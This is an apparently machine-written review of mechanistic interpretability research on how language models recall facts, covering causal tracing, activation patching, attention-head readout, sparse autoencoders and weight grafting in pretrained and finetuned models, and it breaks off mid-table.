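# Factual Recall in Finetuned Language Models: The Evidence on Attention Heads and Sparse Features

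## Facts, finetuning and the tools used to look inside a model

A language model performs factual recall when it continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Researchers usually write the fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, here (France, capital, Paris). The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the object is the answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to trace a neural network's behaviour to particular computations inside it. Factual recall prompts are a convenient test case for the field because they are short and have one right answer.

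Most models in everyday use have also gone through finetuning, a further round of training on a smaller and more specific dataset. This complicates the study of recall because a fact may come from either round of training, and finetuning may have changed how the model retrieves facts it had already learned.

### One prompt, layer by layer

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The capital of France is" becomes five tokens if each word is one token. The model looks up a vector for each token in a table. This vector starts the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. This description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and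 can have tens of thousands in large ones. What one layer adds stays in the vector unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

Write $x_i^l$ for the vector at position $i$ on entering layer $l$. The layer updates it in two steps:

$$x_i^{l,\text{mid}} = x_i^l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{Attn}^{l,h}(x_1^l, \dots, x_i^l)$$

$$x_i^{l+1} = x_i^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{l,\text{mid}})$$

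The sum runs over the layer's $H$ attention heads, and FFN is the layer's feedforward network, which many papers call the MLP. For simplicity, the formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each half of the layer, as does the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

An attention head moves information between positions, and it has four matrices for the job. Take a head working at the last token, "is". The query matrix (Q) turns the vector at "is" into a query, and the key matrix (K) turns the vector at every position so far into a key. The better a key matches the query, the more weight $a_{ij}$ that position gets, and the weights sum to one. The value matrix (V) extracts from each position the content to move. The output projection (O) writes the weighted mixture back into the residual stream at "is":

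$$\text{Attn}_i^{l,h} = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j^l\, W_V W_O$$

If the head puts a weight of 0.8 on "France", most of what it adds at "is" comes from the vector at "France". By layer 20, that vector may hold much more than the country's name. Elhage and colleagues point out that Q and K determine where the information comes from, while V and O determine what the head moves. They also note that the heads in a layer work independently and add their results. Without this additivity, it would make little sense to ask whether a particular head carries an answer.

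The feedforward network works on each position separately. In its simplest form it computes $\sigma(xW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Each neuron compares the input vector $x$ with a pattern stored in $W_{\text{in}}$ and, when they match well, adds its own vector from $W_{\text{out}}$. Researchers therefore often treat the network as a memory. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised example in which a feature for Michael Jordan becomes active at the token "Jordan", and the weights leading out of that feature add facts about him to the stream.

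After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "is" by one more matrix, the unembedding $W_U$. This gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. This step uses only the vector at the last token, "is", so information from "France" can affect the prediction only if attention heads have moved it there.

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, traced prompts of this kind through GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They combined 15 wordings with 15 countries and converted the vector at the last token into vocabulary scores after every layer, as if each layer were the final one. The country's name became noticeable at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10. Two heads, L9H8 and L10H0, attended mostly to the country and copied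 its name to the last token. They argue that a late feedforward network then turns "France" into "Paris". However, L9H8 also does part of this conversion, since its value and output matrices already map some countries to their capitals.

### Pretraining and two kinds of finetuning

Pretraining is the long first round of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text. According to *MoRFI* (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026), the model gets most of its factual knowledge during pretraining, while later stages shape its behaviour and depend on that knowledge. The relevant later stage here is supervised finetuning (SFT), which adjusts the model's weights using example prompts paired with the desired answers.

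SFT can teach a model a way of answering. A pretrained model that would correctly continue "The capital of France is" may respond to "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions, and training on a few thousand examples of short, direct answers will correct this. SFT can also teach facts. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 records that put real actors into invented films, so the model could not have learned the casts in pretraining. They then turned each record into five short articles and five question-and-answer pairs, which gave about 10,000 training examples.

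An experiment has to separate finetuning on facts the model had already learned from finetuning on new facts, because the same result supports different conclusions in each case. Suppose a few attention heads in late layers changed during finetuning, and the model's answers are wrong without them. If the model had already learned the facts, those heads may only handle the question format. If the facts were new, they must be stored somewhere in the changed weights, and the heads may store or retrieve them.

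The dataset alone does not show whether finetuning teaches a model format or new facts. A line about an obscure village teaches format to a model that already has the fact and a new fact to one that lacks it. Dimakopoulos and colleagues therefore tested each pretrained model first, sorted the questions into known and unknown, and trained on mixtures from 0 to 100 per cent unknown. Models trained on a higher share of unknown facts made more errors on separate test questions, so a change inside such a model may also reflect damage. Training on new facts in question form also teaches the form. To account for this, Nief and colleagues used a comparison model trained on data in the same form that did not include the tested relations.

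### Scoring the answer

The usual measure of success is the logit difference, the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one:

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \text{logit}(\text{Rome})$$

The logit difference cancels the effect of any component that raises every city name's logit equally. It is also steadier than probability. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) adds that probability can miss components that work against the right answer. The logit difference shows how far the model separates the two candidates, but not which of their scores moved or whether a third token outranks both.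 An intervention that merely damages the model may lower the score of a confident wrong answer and so look like an improvement.

Direct logit attribution divides the score among the components. The final vector is a sum of everything the layers added, so, with the normalisation held fixed, each logit is a sum too. The share of a component $c$ is

$$\text{DLA}_c(\text{Paris}) = f^c\, W_U[\text{Paris}]$$

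where $f^c$ is the vector that $c$ added at the last token and $W_U[\text{Paris}]$ is the column of the unembedding for "Paris". Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the same formula for a logit difference, with the share for "Rome" subtracted. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) goes a step finer and splits a head's share by source token, so that one can see how much of its push toward "Paris" came from "France" and how much from "capital". The method shows the direct push of each component in a single run. It is blind to indirect help: a head that delivers "France" to a later feedforward network, which then produces "Paris", may get almost no credit.

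### Removing and swapping parts

Ablation removes a component's output and records what fails. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over many prompts. A large drop in performance shows that the behaviour depends on the component, but not what the component contributes, since a head may matter for the sentence's grammar and have nothing to do with the fact being recalled. Later layers may also never receive zeros in normal running, which is why *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, reserves zero ablation for cases with no contrasting prompt available. A small drop is also ambiguous, because other heads may compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that become active when the usual head fails, and cite a study in which the backup recovered about 70 per cent of the loss.

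Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on a clean prompt ("The capital of France is") and a corrupted one ("The capital of Italy is"), then copies one internal vector from one run into the other. The prompts differ only in the country, so any effect has to do with the country, and the test misses the parts of the model that respond to what the prompts share, such as the word "capital". Nief and colleagues object that the copied vector replaces everything earlier layers had put there, so patching does not show whether a component retrieves a fact or passes it along. They therefore swap weights instead of vectors. Path patching is a refinement that changes a component's output along one route only. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, used it to find the heads with the largest direct effect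 on the logits, then worked backwards through the heads that feed into them.

Causal tracing is the form of patching that Meng and colleagues made well known in 2022. It has no second prompt. The experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, which ruins the answer, and then restores one clean internal state at a time. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, write the indirect effect of restoring the state $h_i^{(l)}$, at position $i$ and layer $l$, as

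$$\text{IE} = P_{*,\ \text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

where $P_*[o]$ is the probability of the correct object in the noisy run. A high value shows that this state holds enough to bring back some of the answer. It does not show that the fact is stored there, and the map of high values depends on the noise. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, reproduced a clear peak near layer 16 with noise, then swapped in another subject instead and found that the peak had all but gone. They suspect that the noise pushes the model into states it never reaches on real text. That is a tentative explanation, but the discrepancy itself held up across their settings.

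### Sparse autoencoders

The vector at "France" has to hold many things at once, and its individual numbers seldom correspond to anything a person could name. The usual explanation is superposition: the model represents more features than the vector has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, nearly at right angles to the rest. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns the vector $x$ into a long list of activations $a$, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

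$$a = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = aW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The list is typically 16 to 128 times as long as $x$. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of $a$ is its strength on the current input. Together they make up a sparse feature, or latent. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|a\|_1$$

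The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises any activation, which makes $a$ sparse. Most of its entries end up at zero, so each vector becomes a sum of a few directions. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

An SAE shows which of its directions are active on a prompt, but not whether the model uses them. Experimenters can test this, for example by steering, which means adding a direction to the residual stream, or subtracting it, while the model runs. The SAE's reconstruction is also imperfect. Ferrando and colleagues cite errors of 1 to 15 per cent of the variance, and these errors disturb the model's predictions much more than random noise does. Researchers still dispute how far sparse features can be trusted as units of explanation.

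### Necessary, sufficient, and a worked example

Patching can test whether a component is necessary or sufficient for an answer. Copying a corrupted vector into the clean run ("noising") tests necessity, meaning that the answer fails when that component alone is corrupted. Copying a clean vector into the corrupted run ("denoising") tests sufficiency, meaning that restoring the component brings the answer back even with the rest still corrupted.

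Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show how much the results of breaking and restoring attention heads can differ. If the answer requires both head A and head B, breaking either one prevents the correct answer, but restoring A alone has no effect while B is still corrupted. If either head is sufficient, restoring one recovers the answer, but breaking one changes nothing, so an experimenter who only ablates one head at a time would conclude that neither matters.

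Sufficiency is also a weaker finding than the word suggests. A late vector copied from the clean run already reflects the output of every earlier component that fed into it, so copying that vector alone can restore the answer even when a dozen components contributed to that answer.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the measures are related. The clean prompt is "The capital of France is", the corrupted prompt is "The capital of Italy is", and the experiment is on one attention head in a late layer.

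| Run | Logit for Paris | Logit for Rome | Logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 15.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Clean, head mean-ablated | 13.8 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Corrupted | 9.5 | 12.5 | −3.0 |
| Corrupted, with the head's clean output patched in | 10.5 | 11.9 | −1.4 |

Ablating the head lowers the logit difference between Paris and Rome by 1.5, which is 30 per cent of the original 5.0. Paris still scores well above Rome, so the head contributes to the answer but is not necessary for it. For the patched run, Zhang and Nanda divide the recovery by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. This gives (−1.4 + 3.0) / (5.0 + 3.0) = 0.2, so the head is also far from sufficient.

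Suppose also that, according to direct logit attribution, the head contributes 2.5 of the original 5.0, and that its average output favours neither city. Removing the head should then have lowered the total by 2.5. The total fell by only 1.5, so later components made up the other 1.0.

The relative drop can mislead when the logit difference is small to begin with. For example, if the logit difference for a recently finetuned fact is only 0.5 and ablating the same head lowers it to 0.1, the relative drop is 80 per cent. That makes the head seem to carry nearly the whole fact, but the absolute drop is 0.4, much less than for France. Probabilities also distort the comparison, because a smaller change in the logit difference can produce a larger change in probability. If only the two candidate answers are counted, the probability falls from 99.3 to 97.1 per cent for the France prompt and from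 62.2 to 52.5 per cent for the weaker fact.

### The question

There are four main views on where a finetuned model forms its answer to a factual question and whether a small set of attention heads and sparse features carries that answer. More than one of these views could be true of the same model.

- Facts about the subject accumulate at the subject's own tokens, and attention heads later read the answer out from there to the last token.
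- A model finetuned on new facts can also retrieve the answer at the last token, even when the subject's tokens hold nothing of what it learned in finetuning.
- Many heads and feedforward networks each push part of the way toward the answer, and the right token wins on the total.
- Finetuning adds little machinery of its own and mostly reuses the recall machinery that pretraining built.

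## The view that the subject's tokens gather the answer and attention heads read it out

On this view, the model does much of its recall at the subject's tokens, before the end of the prompt. For example, a model should continue "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". A token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so the model has no information at "Music" about which relation will follow. Feedforward networks add many facts about the company to the residual stream at that position, such as its owner and its line of business. Attention heads in later layers then move the fact that fits the relation to the last token. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of this account as the canonical picture of recall.

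### Causal tracing and the early site

This view grew out of causal tracing. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. One prompt was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should lead to "Seattle". They added noise to the subject, then restored one clean vector at a time, for every position and layer, to map which vectors could bring the answer back.

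Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoration had a strong effect in two regions of the map. One was at the last token of the prompt in the final layers, where the answer has to be present. The other, which nobody had reported before, was at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues call this the early site, although it is in the middle layers. Feedforward outputs accounted for most of its effect, with a peak of 6.6 points against 1.6 for attention.

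A further test, called severing, showed why the feedforward networks matter there. Restoring a clean vector in a low layer might help because later feedforward networks at the same position process it, or because its information travels by another route. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers restored the vector but kept the feedforward outputs at that position fixed to their values under the noise. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention produced no such pattern. The natural reading is that a low-layer vector identifies the subject but does not yet contain the fact, which the middle feedforward networks add.

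From this they proposed that each middle-layer feedforward network takes in an encoding of the subject and outputs remembered properties, and that attention in high layers copies the sum of these outputs to the last token. They also rewrote single facts by changing the weights of one such network. Whether tracing predicts where edits work is a separate dispute.

The weakness of this evidence is that it relies on adding noise. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak in the same model nearly vanished when they swapped in another subject instead, so the early site needed support from a method that leaves the input unchanged.

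### Enrichment, movement and extraction

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied where information travels in a model, whereas causal tracing is used to find where it is located. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, on about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model answered correctly.

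Their main tool, attention knockout, stops the last token from attending to chosen positions. They set the relevant attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so that the weights $a_{ij}$ become zero. Information blocked in one layer could still reach the last token through the next, so they blocked nine adjacent layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, in earlier layers cut it by 35 to 45 per cent. The last token therefore receives the relation before the subject. This order held whether the subject or the relation came first in the prompt.

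The researchers then converted the vector at the last subject token into vocabulary scores at each layer, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent for the averaged embeddings of the subject's tokens in GPT-2 XL. At layer 40, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Setting ten consecutive early feedforward outputs to zero reduced the share by about 88 per cent, while doing the same to attention outputs reduced it by less than 30 per cent. The researchers call this build-up at the subject's tokens "enrichment".

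The measure counts words related to the subject, even if they don't reflect facts about it. The list for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, contained "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The model still has to pick out the answer from the related words that such a vector encodes.

Geva and colleagues argue that attention heads extract the answer from the subject's tokens. For every layer, they converted the combined attention output at the last token into vocabulary scores and checked whether the model's eventual answer ranked first. It did in at least one layer for 68.2 per cent of prompts in GPT-2 XL, compared with 31.3 per cent for feedforward outputs. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the attention figure from 68.2 to 30.2 per cent. Giving the heads less enriched subject vectors, taken from early layers, instead lowered it by up to half. When attention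 did rank the answer first, that answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads were selecting one property from many rather than copying the most prominent one.

Part of this selection may come from heads that store facts in their own weights as well as moving them. Multiplying a head's value and output matrices by the embedding table on both sides shows which tokens the head promotes when it attends to a given token. In 30.2 per cent of the extraction cases in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, at least one head had the answer among the ten tokens it promotes most for part of the subject's name. The calculation is approximate because in a real run the head receives an enriched vector, not a raw embedding.

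The mappings in GPT-2 XL were spread over 150 of the model's 1,200 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. A single fact may need only a few of these heads, and on average about two layers per prompt showed extraction. But the study gives little support to the idea that one small set of heads reads out every fact. In about a third of prompts, no attention layer ranked the answer first, though several weaker contributions could still have produced it.

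Fewer studies have examined how information about the relation moves through the model. When Geva and colleagues replaced the vectors at the non-subject tokens with their early-layer versions, extraction declined much less than it did for the subject, which suggests that the relation is available very early. *Beyond Importance* (2026) points to the first feedforward network as a possible location in GPT-2 small. Swapping that network's output between two prompts gave a sensitivity score of 0.214 when the prompts differed in both subject and relation, 0.172 when they shared only the subject, and 0.081 when they shared only the relation. The network therefore responds mainly to the relation. Attention in layer 9 showed the reverse pattern, as the three-step account predicts for subject retrieval. Zero ablation ranked the first feedforward network only ninth of 24 components, so a study that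 relied on ablation could easily have missed it.

### Enrichment in one model: athletes and their sports

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind looked for the layers that perform enrichment in a much narrower task. They gave the openly available model Pythia 2.8B the names of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, and asked for the sport. Each prompt began with a worked example about Tiger Woods and golf. Names make a good test because neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies the sport, so the model has to combine them first.

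Attention in layers 0 and 1 combines the name tokens by bringing the earlier ones to the final one. Ablating either of these attention layers was catastrophic. Feedforward layers 2 to 6 then turn the combined name into a vector from which the sport can be read. A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, identified the sport with about 90 per cent accuracy by layer 6 and improved little after layer 8. Replacing all attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages only slightly harmed the lookup.

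The team also fed the model each name alone, and the probe could still predict the sport only slightly less accurately. This is the most direct evidence for one of the view's central claims, that the model retrieves facts about a subject before it sees any question about them.

To study the readout, the team measured the direct effect of each attention head on the answer by patching in its output from a prompt about an athlete in another sport. A few heads stood out, especially head 20 of layer 16 (L16H20), which attends from the last token to the end of the name. The team then replaced everything the model computes from layer 16 onwards with a three-way classifier built only from this head's value and output matrices and the unembedding. Accuracy fell from 100 to 98 per cent. The next five most important heads took much of their input from L16H20, because it also writes to the residual stream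 at the name.

That is about as close as the literature comes to a single head carrying an answer, but the task was easy. With only three possible answers, guessing would be right a third of the time. The team also kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above one half, and they note that this filter may have let in some lucky guesses. Accuracy also doesn't reflect the contribution of later heads that only strengthen the answer already ranked first. The circuit with a simplified lookup and readout reached 85 per cent accuracy when it stopped at layer 6 and up to 94 per cent with more layers.

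In a follow-up, a Google DeepMind team tried to work out how layers 2 to 6 perform the lookup and, by its own account, mostly failed. Two results count against the simple hypothesis that single neurons detect a full name and write out everything the model has learned about that person. Cutting the connections between these feedforward layers lowered performance, so the later layers build on the earlier ones. And when the team ablated neurons one at a time and checked nine facts about Michael Jordan, a neuron's importance for one fact was almost unrelated to its importance for another.

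One neuron in layer 5 was more active for baseball players than for other athletes. Ablating it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But in Wikipedia text, the neuron also responded to the word "External" in "External Links", so it is not specific to baseball.

The neat block of five layers is partly a result of the simplification. The team could have ended it at almost any layer from 4 to 15, and accuracy rose gradually as they included more layers. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), which traced how individual facts reach the subject's tokens, likewise found that the layers involved need not be adjacent and can substitute for one another. Enrichment does occur, but ablating a single layer is a poor way to detect it because other layers can compensate.

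### Readout in one model: two heads in GPT-2 small

In Lv and colleagues' work on capital cities, two reading heads, L9H8 and L10H0, bring the country's name to the last token. The more weight each head put on the country, the more strongly its output pointed toward that country's name, with correlations of 0.77 for L9H8 and 0.90 for L10H0.

Head L9H8 is active mainly on prompts about countries. It can map some countries to their capitals from the raw embedding of the country's name, without enrichment, which makes it a small example of the fact-storing heads that Geva and colleagues describe. Head L10H0 has no such mapping and is active across many tasks, including some that require no stored facts. Lv and colleagues think it amplifies whichever answer is already ahead.

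Their account differs from Geva and colleagues' in the last of the three steps. Geva and colleagues have the heads extract the answer from the subject. Here the heads mostly deliver "France", and the feedforward network of layer 10 completes the change to "Paris" at the last token. That network's output has almost no similarity to the direction of either word. To find out how it could still change the outcome, the researchers fitted the output as a weighted sum of what the layer had received plus a constant vector. They then projected the constant onto the plane spanned by the country and capital directions. Within that plane, it pointed close to the direction from the country to the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946.

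However, a constant vector is the same whichever country the prompt names, so it can favour capitals over countries but is unlikely to explain why the model chooses Paris over Rome. That choice must depend on something specific to France, and the mapping inside L9H8 is the most likely source the study identifies. If so, the study disagrees with Geva and colleagues less than it appears to, because a head supplies the particular answer while the feedforward network raises the whole class of answers above the class of subjects. The network's constant contribution would largely cancel out in the logit difference between Paris and Rome.

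### Seventeen models, and the exception of Qwen

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-style models, several of them small. Choe and colleagues repeated the main tests on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The DeepSeek models are distilled, meaning they are existing Qwen or LLaMA models trained on the outputs of a stronger model. For each model, Choe and colleagues used 100 prompts that it answered correctly, and they focused on the last token of the subject.

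The first experiments used restoration, the causal tracing procedure of Meng and colleagues. In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early feedforward outputs brought back much of the answer. In the Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on them, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen and DeepSeek models, the attention effect was concentrated in a single early layer.

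They then severed each module at the layer where its effect was most concentrated, freezing it in its corrupted state, and measured how far the average recovery fell. If early attention carries the fact in Qwen, freezing it should remove most of the benefit of a restored vector.

| Model | Fall after severing the feedforward network | Fall after severing attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 70 per cent | 31 per cent |
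| LLaMA-3.2 (1B) | 89 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Qwen-2.5 (1.5B) | 84 per cent | 8 per cent |
| DeepSeek model based on Qwen (1.5B) | 84 per cent | none |

In Qwen, early attention looks important when tested by restoration but nearly irrelevant when tested by severing. Choe and colleagues attribute this conflict to how attention and feedforward networks handle information. Attention has many routes, so information that one frozen layer doesn't carry can arrive through another. A feedforward network works only on its own position, so freezing it cuts the process directly. If this explanation is right, severing systematically understates the importance of attention.

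In their remaining test, a knockout, they set a module's output at the last subject token to zero for five consecutive layers. They measured the share of the top 50 tokens that relate to the subject, as Geva and colleagues had done to score enrichment, but also accepted close synonyms. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, the large drop came from knocking out early feedforward layers. In the Qwen-based models, knocking out early attention also caused a large drop, so the researchers conclude that these models store a substantial part of their facts in early attention.

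The drop alone does not show that early attention stores facts. In the athlete study, removing early attention severely damaged recall even though feedforward layers did the lookup, because the model could no longer put the name together. Choe and colleagues tested a version of this objection by repeating the restoration test on single-token subjects, which need no assembly. Early attention remained prominent in Qwen, which counts against the objection. But severing the feedforward network removed more than 80 per cent of the recovery in the Qwen-based models too. Alternative routes can explain the small figures for attention, but they do not weaken the evidence from these large feedforward figures. Early attention probably does more in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL, but Qwen still appears to need its early feedforward networks.

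The division between families has exceptions too. GPT-2 Large also showed a marked early attention effect under restoration, and LLaMA-3.2-3B lost most when Choe and colleagues knocked out early attention. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results. They looked for a cause in the size of the feedforward networks, the number of heads, the type of attention and the vocabulary, but none of these predicted the pattern.

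### Diffusion models and other routes to the last token

Masked diffusion language models provide a harder test of the view. Such a model starts with a row of blank positions and fills them in over several steps, and every position can draw on the tokens before and after it. The subject's tokens can therefore receive information about the relation even when it comes later in the prompt. If facts gather at the subject in autoregressive models only because its tokens cannot draw on a later relation, the early site should disappear in masked diffusion models.

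In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) ran causal tracing on two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and on a conventional model of similar size for each. All four had an early site at the last subject token, carried mainly by feedforward networks, and a late site at the answer position, where attention dominated. LLaDA is the more informative case because it was trained from scratch, while Dream started from Qwen's weights and may have inherited this pattern.

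The early site was weaker in the diffusion models. For facts that both models in a pair predicted with similar confidence, LLaDA's peak reached 18 to 57 per cent of its partner's, and Dream's reached 41 to 72 per cent. Park and Jo infer that these models spread recall over more layers and positions.

Their results also bear on the dispute over Qwen. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they found an effect from early attention, but it was secondary to that of the feedforward site. This fits the reading in which Qwen relies on both. It is not a strict replication of Choe and colleagues, because the facts were different and the model had been finetuned to follow instructions.

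*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined LLaDA in finer detail and corrupted the subject with masks, which avoids the doubts about noise. Restoring the feedforward outputs at the subject's tokens in layers 0 to 8 gave a recovery score of 0.917, close to the 0.967 for restoring them in every layer. Restoring them in layers 18 to 25 gave only 0.207. Attention's effect was almost entirely in layer 0. Restoring that attention layer together with feedforward layers 1 to 8 worked as well as restoring the whole early block, but neither part was enough alone. This pattern resembles the one in the athlete study, with a brief stage of attention followed by a longer feedforward lookup.

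Other results limit how much of recall this route can explain. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found both the early and late sites in every language model it tested, but only the late site in LLaVA-style models, which are existing language models trained to accept images. These models still contain the early feedforward layers that recall facts about a written name, but they fail to use them when the subject is shown in an image.

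Models also recall facts that change over time in more than one way. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied questions that specify a year, in four open-weight models. The year partly acted by changing the vector at the subject's last token, from which attention heads read the result. Information about the year also reached the prompt's last token directly, and feedforward networks there turned it into a preference for the right answer. The two contributions were additive, and the models used both for most questions. For facts learned in finetuning, Nief and colleagues report that computation at the prompt's last token can produce the answer without any enrichment at the subject.

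## The view that a finetuned model also retrieves the answer at the last token

Nearly all the evidence for enrichment comes from facts that models learned in pretraining. Models may recall facts learned in finetuning differently. On this view, the model can retrieve the answer at the last token of the prompt, even from a subject vector that contains no information about the new fact. This adds a second pathway alongside enrichment. Nief and colleagues call it the recall pathway, using "recall" in a narrower sense than in "factual recall". Their evidence comes from dynamic weight grafting, which an early version of their paper, *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction* (Nief, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), describes in detail.

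### What activation patching overwrites

Suppose a model has learned from finetuning that Keanu Reeves starred in an invented film with Meryl Streep, and the prompt is "Keanu Reeves starred in a movie with". An experimenter copies the vector at "with" after layer 12 from the finetuned model into the pretrained one, which then outputs "Meryl". Layer 12 may have retrieved the name or only passed it along from an earlier layer.

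Copying in the other direction has a similar problem. If a pretrained vector replaces a finetuned one at "with" in an early layer, it may erase information that determines where later heads attend. In a late layer, it may erase a name that attention has already moved there. The model answers incorrectly in both cases, so the error does not show which part did the retrieving.

A more careful form of patching replaces only the part of the vector that lies along a chosen set of directions $v$:

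$$\tilde{\lambda} = \lambda^A - \text{proj}_v \lambda^A + \text{proj}_v \lambda^B$$

Here $\lambda^A$ is the vector in the run under study and $\lambda^B$ is the vector from the other run. The method leaves the rest of the stream intact, but it still doesn't isolate what one layer does, because a direction that encodes "Meryl" encodes it no matter which layer wrote it.

The objection is strongest against copying whole residual stream vectors. Copying a single head's output overwrites much less, but the head computed that output from the other run's inputs, which may already have contained the answer.

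### Swapping weights at one position

Dynamic weight grafting leaves the residual stream alone and changes the computation instead. At each token position $t$, the experimenter chooses which model supplies the weights of each component $c$:

$$\tilde{\theta}_c(t) = \begin{cases} \theta_c^{\text{pre}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0 \\ \theta_c^{\text{ft}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1 \end{cases}$$

The labels "pre" and "ft" stand for the pretrained and finetuned models, and $\gamma_c(t)$ is a switch for component $c$, which can be a whole layer or one matrix, such as the query matrix of layer 12. Earlier grafting methods used one setting of the switches for the entire prompt, so they could not separate computation at the subject from computation at the end.

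The method needs a separate forward pass for each position. With finetuned weights at the last token only, the example prompt runs as follows:

1. At "Keanu" and "Reeves", the pretrained weights run through every layer. The experimenter saves the resulting keys and values. They may reflect what pretraining taught the model about Reeves, but nothing about the invented film.
2. The pretrained weights also run at "starred", "in", "a" and "movie".
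3. At "with", the finetuned weights take over. Their queries are matched against the saved keys, their output projection writes the weighted mixture of saved values into the stream, and their feedforward networks process the result.
4. The pretrained model's unembedding turns the final vector into scores.

If "Meryl" now ranks high, the finetuned weights at "with" have produced her name from a subject vector that finetuning never changed. Grafting the first entity, meaning the tokens of the first actor's name, tests the opposite arrangement, with the finetuned weights running at "Keanu Reeves" and the pretrained weights everywhere else. A correct answer then means that the finetuned weights added the new fact to the residual stream at the name and that the pretrained weights could read it out, as Geva and colleagues' account would predict.

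A successful graft is easier to interpret than a failed one. Grafting combines weights that were never trained together, and the resulting model sometimes puts most of its probability on common words such as "the". Nief and colleagues suspect that the mismatch makes the model uncertain, so it defaults to frequent tokens. A low score might therefore reflect this mismatch rather than a missing fact.

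### Two pathways in four models

Nief and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers), Gemma 1.1 2B (18 layers), Pythia 2.8B (32 layers) and GPT-2 XL (48 layers). Besides the records that put real actors into invented films, they built two more datasets of the same size. One had invented actors as well as invented films, and the other had real actors shuffled among real films, so that the new facts contradicted old ones. They finetuned the models for ten epochs on this data.

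One test prompt followed the pattern of the Keanu Reeves example, and the other was a question ending in "A: An actor named". Both named one actor and asked for the co-star without giving the film's title. The training data included a question template worded almost the same as the test question, so these tests show where the model retrieves a well-practised fact, but not how far that fact generalises.

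An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five highest-scoring tokens. This leniency was reasonable because "starred in a movie with" can continue with "a" or "an" as naturally as with a name. In one Gemma run with a graft at the first actor's name, "a" received 36.5 per cent of the probability. The correct "Robert" received only 1.6 per cent but ranked fourth, so the answer still counted as correct.

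The table gives the results for the prompt that ends in "with", using the dataset of real actors and invented films.

| Positions with finetuned weights | Top-5 accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | Near zero |
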